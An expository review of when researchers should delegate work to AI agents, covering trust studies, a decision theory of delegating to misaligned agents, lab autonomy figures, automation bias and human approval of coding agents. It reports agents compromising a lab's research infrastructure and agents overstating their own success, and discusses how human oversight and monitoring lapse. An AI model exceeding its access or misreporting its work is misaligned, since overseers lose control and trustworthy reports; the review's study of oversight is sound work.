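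Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

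weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues scored how much people relied on advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people, a Cohen's d of 0.42. The effect was similar (0.44) when people predicted romantic attraction, about as subjective a task as the researchers could think of. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

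The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, too, people who hadn't seen the model make a mistake either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start out willing to rely on an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail.

Experts were less willing to take advice from the start. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source (Cohen's d = 0.60). They mostly ignored advice from an algorithm, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's.

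These results suggest that alignment researchers will under-trust AI, because they are experts who have seen AI systems make many mistakes. But the people who watched the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments learned the true answer after each forecast, and researchers often don't find out whether an AI's work was right. They will notice a crashed training run, but may never discover that an explanation of why a score rose is wrong. If aversion comes from seeing errors, it should be strongest towards work whose errors are easy to see, which is often the safest work to delegate.

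### Responsibility and authorship

A scientist whose name is on a paper answers for its errors, whoever or whatever made them. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) looked at how this responsibility affects the early stages of research. They held online sessions of 60 to 90 minutes with 15 researchers, mostly PhD students, in fields from astrophysics to labour history. Participants thought aloud as they explored the literature around a paper, picked out possible research directions and judged AI-written summaries. They used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks; Elicit, which summarises collections of papers; and a language model of their choice.

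Nine of the 15 thought researchers had to make the core judgements about value, relevance and correctness themselves, because an AI can't bear responsibility for them. Ten limited AI to low-stakes tasks. A professor who studies misinformation used it only for "very trivial, minor things" and never to form research questions or hypotheses.

The tasks participants delegated weren't always low-stakes. Gautam and Choi count one PhD student among those who restricted AI to low-stakes work, but the student used ChatGPT to get a general overview of the literature or to find a research gap. The choice of gap determines what the whole project is about. The student may have done the later analysis without AI and still let it influence the most important decision.

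Eleven participants described their trust in AI as fragile and said they had to re-establish it by checking. Eight repeatedly verified details such as names, years and citations by hand. These checks will catch an invented reference but not an omission. All 15 also relied on clues such as whether they knew a paper's author, which is evidence about the paper, not about the AI's summary. The sessions can't show how common this is among researchers, and people may check more carefully with an observer on the call.

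Some researchers also worry about what counts as their own work, which a more accurate AI wouldn't resolve. Angelini and Lyrvall cite interviews with doctoral students writing in a second language, who were unsure where legitimate help ended and plagiarism began.

### Enjoyment of the work

Respondents to Anthropic's staff survey said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One interviewee was less likely to use Claude on more exciting tasks. Some missed writing code by hand, including an engineer who had been programming for 25 years and took much of their professional satisfaction from it. Others found they had only cared about what the code could do.

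Boring tasks are often repetitive and easy to check, so the survey can't separate the effect of boredom from that of reliability. In alignment research, a task can be boring without AI being reliable at it. Reading hundreds of transcripts of a model's conversations is tedious, but a careful reader might notice that the model has learned to dodge questions instead of answering honestly. A researcher who delegates the reading because it is dull has no particular reason to think the AI will notice this.

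The staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. If researchers don't have time to run an extra experiment themselves, it won't happen unless they delegate it. Even unreliable help is then worth having, as long as an undetected error doesn't mislead the rest of the project.

### Handing over one decision or all of them

The cost model treats the AI's errors as accidents. But an AI with different aims from its user's could understand the situation perfectly and still choose something the user wouldn't want. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when it is rational to delegate to such an agent. They assume that the person and the agent each have definite beliefs and values and choose whatever they expect to be best.

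If the agent shares the person's values, only its beliefs matter. An earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues says that the person should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if they "totally trust" the agent. This means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

E_person[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Whenever the person learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, the person also comes to expect X to be at least t.

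Herrmann and colleagues then allow the person's and the agent's values to differ. They prove that handing over every decision is rational only if the agent shares every preference between options that the person would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. For example, if the person would still prefer experiment A to experiment B, the agent must prefer A too. A single disagreement breaks the condition, because the person might face exactly that choice.

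Delegating one decision or one kind of decision requires much less. The agent only has to do better on average than the person would, judged by the person's own values, over the decisions that are likely to come up. In one example from the paper, a box pays −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it closed pays nothing. Alice always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before choosing, but opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than it is to her. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. With his skewed values, they earn her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

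In another example, Bob thinks exactly as Alice does but has access to two better boxes. He averages 1.90 per decision and she averages 0.67, so she gains by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23 per decision. Similarly, delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI can be rational if it can run experiments that people can't.

The more varied the decisions an agent makes, the closer the situation comes to the one the theorem describes. Good reasons for letting an agent write the code are therefore not enough to justify letting it choose the project. Still, the theorem doesn't prove that automating a whole research project would be irrational, since even a large project involves a limited set of decisions. The weaker test for a single kind of decision is hard to apply because it requires estimating the agent's values, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to measure.

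### Which reasons track reliability

The effort of checking the AI's work is the reason most closely tied to reliability, because it depends on how often the AI errs and whether anyone will notice. People decide poorly what to delegate when they misjudge their own ability to catch errors. Seeing the AI fail is also evidence about its reliability, but people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, and they can only react to the errors they find.

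Researchers can tell little about how well an AI will do a task from whether the task seems subjective, whether it is enjoyable, or whether the AI appears to be only helping. These factors can lead to the right choice by luck, as when a researcher keeps project selection because it is the interesting part. A researcher's responsibility for a task is no better a guide to the AI's reliability, but it often rises with the harm an error would do. Greater potential harm is a good reason to keep a task or check it more carefully.

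Researchers who keep tasks because they doubt AI's reliability should become more willing to delegate as AI improves than those who are protecting authorship or work they enjoy. At Anthropic, the share of Claude Code use that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9% between February and August 2025. Staff described the boundary around such tasks as a "moving target" that they renegotiated as the models improved, so they had probably kept at least some tasks because they doubted the models' reliability.

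## What do AI labs delegate, and how often do agents succeed?

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in autumn 2026 on how much of their research they delegate to AI agents. The figures cover all of the labs' AI research, not just alignment. But alignment researchers also write training code, run experiments and read transcripts, so these figures are more relevant to them than surveys of biologists and physicists.

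### How much work the agents do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of one agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. OpenAI's November report gave an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

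Running time measures activity, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent solving the problem. But it does indicate how closely anyone can follow the work. At 5.7 agent-workdays, a researcher who did nothing but review for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent running time. In practice, researchers probably have to judge most of the work by its results.

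In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic instead estimates how much of each kind of work Claude does. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated them on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work (level 4, with a person supervising), up from under 1% in February. None of the work reached level 5. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, but a constant bias would distort the 26% more than the rise.

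In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark doesn't include a figure for AI's share of the work, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

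The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whose agents are better. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work it measured, while OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that people chose to delegate. Anthropic can also count a task as AI-led when a person supervised it, but OpenAI's November estimate counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

### How OpenAI counts successes

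OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over the same period, their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

Some of the remaining tasks may still have succeeded after a researcher corrected the agent. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That achievement is compatible with frequent intervention, since an agent that can do a task with direction may still fail at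 it more often than not when left alone.

For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether tasks had succeeded. The figures group tasks by the estimated time a person would need and exclude those whose outcome was uncertain. If 35 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed, and 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 35 out of 70, or 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

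The uncertain cases probably aren't spread evenly across research stages. A classifier can check whether a program passes its tests, but it has much less evidence for judging an agent's explanation of why an honesty score rose. It may also count a plausible but wrong explanation as a success. If the November estimates share these features, the 46% mostly describes tasks with clear success criteria.

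The success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. To take an invented example, if agents succeeded at 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, their overall success rate would change with the mix of tasks even if the agents didn't improve.

| Month | Routine tasks | Difficult tasks | Overall success rate |
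|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26% | 74% | 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23% |
| October | 72% | 28% | 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46% |

The success rate doubles only because researchers have learned what to delegate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. But in September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If their three-hour tasks also became harder, the 46% understates how much the agents improved.

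Giving the March and October agents the same set of tasks would distinguish between the two explanations. If the agents improved, researchers have some reason to trust them with tasks they used to keep. If researchers only got better at choosing which tasks to delegate, they save time on those tasks but have no new reason to delegate others.

### Deciding what to work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research and measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

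Token counts are a poor measure of how much agents influence research, however. An agent might write 200 tokens recommending one experiment over another, then 50,000 tokens of code for that experiment. Even if researchers regularly followed such recommendations, planning would make up a tiny share of the agent's output.

Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests how well models judge ideas in AI safety. It has 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, which Claude Opus 4.6 helped generate. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, and a model has to pick the one they preferred in each pair. At first, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Anthropic then let the raters discuss their scores and kept the judgements they felt confident about. It estimates that researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable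 5, the best model in the test, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time at its highest effort setting.

With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. TASTE mainly measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show when the model is right and the researchers are wrong. If experts barely agree before they talk to each other, a single researcher's approval of an agent's choice of project is weak evidence that the choice was good.

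### Designing experiments

AI systems can already create datasets and work towards a better score on a metric that people have defined, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They have had less success with whole research projects. The article describes early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a new machine-learning technique that matches the gains from a recent human-written paper they have never seen. The paper's technique has an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning against relying on an agent's own account of its success.

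InnovationEval has so far used a single technique for comparison, which is a demanding standard because papers tend to report the ideas that worked. Many human researchers with the same budget might also fall short. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also describes agents' performance on such work as poor.

OpenAI's researchers say agents have begun to contribute ideas. In interviews for the November report, they said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

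### Building and running

Agents' success rates vary a lot even within engineering. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Someone who trusts a coding agent equally on both kinds of task will therefore trust it too much to write inference code or too little to monitor training runs.

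Success rates alone don't show whether writing inference code or monitoring training runs is safer to delegate. Engineers can compare new inference code's output and speed with the old code's, so they should catch many of the failures before they do harm. But when an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, there may be no sign that anything is wrong. A team could reasonably let agents attempt the inference code, discard most of what they write, and have a second monitor watch the training runs.

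Agents also help people who are stuck. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

As agents write more code, checking it takes up more of people's time. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the benefit of speeding up one part of a process:

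overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the time that part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Review and other work then take up about 91% of the time. To go faster than that, a company has to speed up review, either by having AI do it or by checking less.

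### Analysing and communicating

OpenAI's interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", careless output that AI produces in bulk. These complaints don't show how often agents get an analysis wrong. A success rate for analysis would also be difficult to interpret, because computing it requires knowing which analyses were right.

AI results may need substantial correction even in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Any competent reader can confirm a sign error once someone points it out, but if an agent overstates what an honesty test shows about deception, reviewers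 may still disagree after the problem has been pointed out, and later studies may build on the claim in the meantime.

### Assessing overall safety

OpenAI says people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

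People base such decisions on evidence that AI systems increasingly help to select. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and that about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers. The company would struggle to have people read all 100,000, but if the system ranks a serious case too low, the people responsible for judging safety may never see it.

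### What staff surveys add

AI companies also ask their staff how useful the models are. In a survey of 101 people included in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that they find agents very valuable, but someone could give the same answer whether they trusted agents with whole projects or used them only to write code.

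Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The survey isn't public, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report only summarises the results.

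Other staff figures are estimates of productivity. In an Anthropic system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3, which was raised by a few very large estimates. Contributors to *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the numbers were inflated, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts similar doubt on a later claim about the model Claude Mythos. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The Redwood piece disputes this too, and guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough.

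METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside measurement that doesn't rely on what staff believe about themselves. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to less clearly defined research.

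None of these survey results shows which stages of their work alignment researchers would delegate. Finding out would require a survey with separate questions about each stage and about whether they would check the output. It would also need to include researchers outside the companies that make the agents.

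## When do people stop checking automation?

AI companies measure how much work their agents do but publish little about how carefully people check it. Most of the evidence on checking comes from older research on pilots, doctors and plant operators, who also supervise machines that are usually right. Their supervision tends to fail in two ways. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

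Suppose the team that wants a less deceptive chatbot has an agent summarise each day's transcripts. A researcher who stops reading the transcripts because the summaries have been accurate for a month may have become complacent. A colleague would be showing automation bias if they read the transcripts, suspected the chatbot of dodging questions, and then dropped the suspicion because the agent reported that the chatbot had become more honest.

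### Watching a machine while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

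Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the failures weren't hard to see. They missed failures when they also had to fly a plane. A researcher who supervises coding agents is likewise usually doing other work at the same time, because the point of using agents is to free up time for it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Both affect experts as well as novices. According to the review, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This isn't very surprising if the trouble lies in where people direct their attention, since experienced pilots can't apply their experience to a gauge they aren't looking at.

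*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews 74 papers, selected from 13,821, and lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias, since all three strain people's attention. But hard tasks can also keep people alert. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis with a longer version of the review, cites an experiment in which people did better on more difficult trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. The thesis also cites evidence that familiarity with a particular system made people worse at monitoring it, and that people miss more errors when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable.

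It is sensible to check a machine less as it improves, up to a point. In the cost model for delegation, e was the AI's error rate and d the chance of catching an error, so the share of outputs with an uncaught error is e × (1 − d). Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and its user starts skimming and catches only 20% of errors instead of 80%:

before: 0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4%

after: 0.05 × (1 − 0.20) = 4%

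The agent makes a quarter as many mistakes as before, but just as many get past the user. The time saved might be worth it, but the user would be wrong to think that a more reliable agent had made the finished work more reliable.

### When the advice is wrong

Goddard's thesis pools four medical experiments that compared decisions made with and without faulty computer output. The percentages below are the shares of cases in which people made the wrong decision.

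| Task | With faulty output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading electrocardiograms (1995) | 87% | 70% |
| Reading electrocardiograms (2003) | 52% | 43% |
| Checking infusion orders for children (2006) | 53% | 40% |
| Reading electrocardiograms (2009) | 40% | 26% |

Faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by a pooled estimate of 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Across all the cases combined, people were wrong 54% of the time with the faulty output and 42% without it, a difference of about 12 wrong decisions per hundred cases. Most of the wrong decisions made with faulty output would therefore probably have happened without it. The infusion experiment is also hard to compare with the others because it tested computer-generated orders against handwritten ones, so the nurses weren't weighing a machine's opinion against their own.

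Automation bias is easier to see when someone has the right answer, consults a machine, and changes to a wrong one. In four other studies that Goddard reviewed, clinicians did this in 6% to 11% of cases. But they usually corrected more answers than they got wrong by switching. In one of the studies, they went from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians went from right to wrong in 7% of cases. A laboratory that measured only whether agents improved its average results could easily miss the errors they introduced.

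Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

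So experience helped more than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions might suggest, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the product was imaginary. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a tool that a clinic would keep using. The order of events is realistic, however, because someone who starts using a good AI agent will often see a run of correct work before the first mistake.

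Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, and the model influenced their reasoning even when it was wrong. Language models may mislead people more than older systems did, because they can produce equally fluent arguments for wrong and right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

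### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

A system that suggests a diagnosis leaves the doctor to decide what to do about it, whereas an AI agent may also decide and act. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of automation by the kind of work the machine does. The research examples in the table are illustrative.

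| Type | In a hospital | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Alerting staff to abnormal symptoms | Finding papers, collecting transcripts |
| Analysing it | Making a diagnosis | Explaining why an honesty score rose |
| Choosing what to do | Recommending a treatment | Picking the next experiment |
| Acting | Controlling an infusion pump | Writing the code and starting the run |

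Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different types to different degrees. For example, an agent might analyse the results without help but let a person choose the next experiment.

More automation tends to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of one type of work or also took on a later type in the table.

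The experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. For each experiment, it asked whether a higher degree of automation went with a higher or lower rank for performance, and expressed the answer as Kendall's tau. Leaving out ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. Suppose people recover from a breakdown best with the least automated of three systems, worst with the middle one, and moderately well with the most automated. Performance improves with more automation in one of the three pairs of systems and worsens in the other two, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

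Across the experiments, more automation tended to improve routine performance (average τ = +0.51) but worsen performance when people had to take over after a complete breakdown (−0.34). It also tended to leave people less aware of what was going on (−0.29). The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared systems for gathering and analysing information with systems that also helped choose or carry out actions, where τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. One explanation is that people who still choose the actions understand the situation well enough to carry on alone.

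Rankings don't measure the size of an effect. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people took over, so the −0.90 probably rests on very few of them. Most of the participants were students. The result also concerns breakdowns that people can see. It would apply to a team whose agent stopped working halfway through a series of experiments it had chosen, when nobody else knew why it had chosen them. It is weaker evidence about whether the team would notice a mistake in the agent's analysis while the agent was still running.

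Experts may not show the lumberjack effect at all. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested trained operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no support for it. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve failed in the simulation, but the system that helped operators follow procedures kept working, and better help could well have made the valve problem easier to manage. The study didn't measure routine performance, and with only eight crews per condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they don't show that the effect exists among experts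 at work, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question. Alignment researchers are experts doing complex work, so the meta-analysis gives only tentative grounds for keeping people involved in choosing experiments.

### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of prompts. A blog post, *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), gives 97% for prompts about individual commands, also from Anthropic's data. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of prompt.

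Neither of them shows how often people approve an action without reading it. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of which they should refuse. One reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30. The other reads none, but stops the agent 30 times at random moments after changing their mind about the task. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the second user lets through about 29 of the 30 bad actions. We can't tell the two users apart without knowing which actions they should have refused.

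Claude Code users can choose to have every action approved automatically. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki about AI, Anthropic's February 2026 analysis found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. The rate at which people interrupted Claude also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% to about 9%.

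Anthropic interprets the change as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also cautions, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may only be changing a default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. A selection effect could also contribute, because people who find that Claude makes too many mistakes may give up before their 750th session. Those who remain would then be more trusting on average even if nobody's trust had grown.

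The experienced users' interruptions suggest that they are still paying attention, but interruptions could become more frequent even if users were catching fewer of Claude's mistakes. Once users turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt Claude to stop a bad action that they could previously have stopped by refusing to approve it.

Like the people in the 1993 flight simulator, the experienced users now watch a system that mostly works instead of making each decision, and they are probably doing something else at the same time. The laboratory research suggests that they will miss some failures they would have noticed with their full attention. The usage data can't confirm this, because they don't count missed errors. Some users may have learned which tasks Claude does reliably, in which case checking those less is reasonable.

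People also usually leave Claude Code to work for only a short time. The median turn, from a user's request until Claude stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to 45 minutes in January 2026. For typical users, repetition is probably a bigger problem than long periods of monitoring.

One alternative to asking for the user's attention so often is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that it can't do anything dangerous. Anthropic notes that this is safe but takes effort to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox works equally well whether or not the user is paying attention, but it protects only against harmful actions, so the agent can still misinterpret an experiment.

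### Remedies for over-reliance

Explanations of how a machine reached its answer give people more to check. Goddard cites a study in which people relied on a decision aid more appropriately when they understood its reasoning. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, also found benefits from making automation's workings visible, but only when the automation controlled individual components of a system. The benefits didn't appear in a further experiment with automation that carried out procedures for the operator, and they advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. AI agents do far more than carry out procedures, so there is little reason to assume that explanations will help people catch the agents' mistakes.

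Some evidence also supports *displayed confidence*. In an experiment that Goddard describes, people relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice than when it gave a single overall figure. Updated levels show people which advice needs more attention, as long as the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. For tasks such as coding, researchers can test this by comparing an agent's confidence with how often its programs pass. Testing it is much harder for claims about what an experiment implies, because there may be no agreed answers to compare them with.

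Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The studies in which clinicians switched from right to wrong answers in 6% to 11% of cases did this, because the researchers needed to know what the clinicians thought before consulting the tool. So committing first doesn't eliminate automation bias. It may reduce it, but finding out would require a comparison with people who saw the tool's answer straight away.

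Committing first would leave a record even if it didn't reduce the bias. Before opening the agent's analysis, a researcher could write down why they think the honesty score rose. If the two explanations differ and the researcher adopts the agent's, the team at least knows there was a disagreement to look into. Doing this for everything would use up much of the time that delegation saves, so it makes most sense for the few conclusions a project depends on.

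The evidence on telling people to be careful is mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulation study in which participants who had learned about automation bias, and whose instructions encouraged them to verify the system, did better than a control group. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded that instructions can't prevent the bias. Both could be right if instructions reduce the bias without removing it. Making people accountable for their decisions increased vigilance in two of the studies Goddard reviewed. In a third, imposing accountability made no difference, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors.

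In the same flight-simulation study, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Similarly, two reviewers who read the same agent-written summary may both accept it for the same reason. Having the second reviewer start from the transcripts, without seeing the summary, would probably work better, though the study didn't test this.

According to Goddard and colleagues, designers can also reduce automation bias by having the system provide information instead of recommendations, or by displaying its advice less prominently on the screen. For example, an agent could show the results of three training methods without saying which is best, though it would still have chosen which results to show.

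*Planted errors* are known mistakes that someone mixes into a machine's real output to see whether reviewers find them. In the flight-simulator experiment, people noticed more failures when the routine's reliability varied, which is some reason to think that planted errors would also keep reviewers alert. But the participants were watching for malfunctions in a simulated aircraft, not judging research. The better argument for planted errors is that they let people estimate d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, instead of guessing it.

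### What a clean audit shows

In a random audit, someone checks a random sample of a system's outputs thoroughly. Suppose an auditor examines 300 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the auditor recognises a share d of the errors, the chance of this result is

(1 − d × p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time. Solving for p gives

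p = (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) / d ≈ 0.01 / d

| Share of errors the auditor recognises | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No limit |

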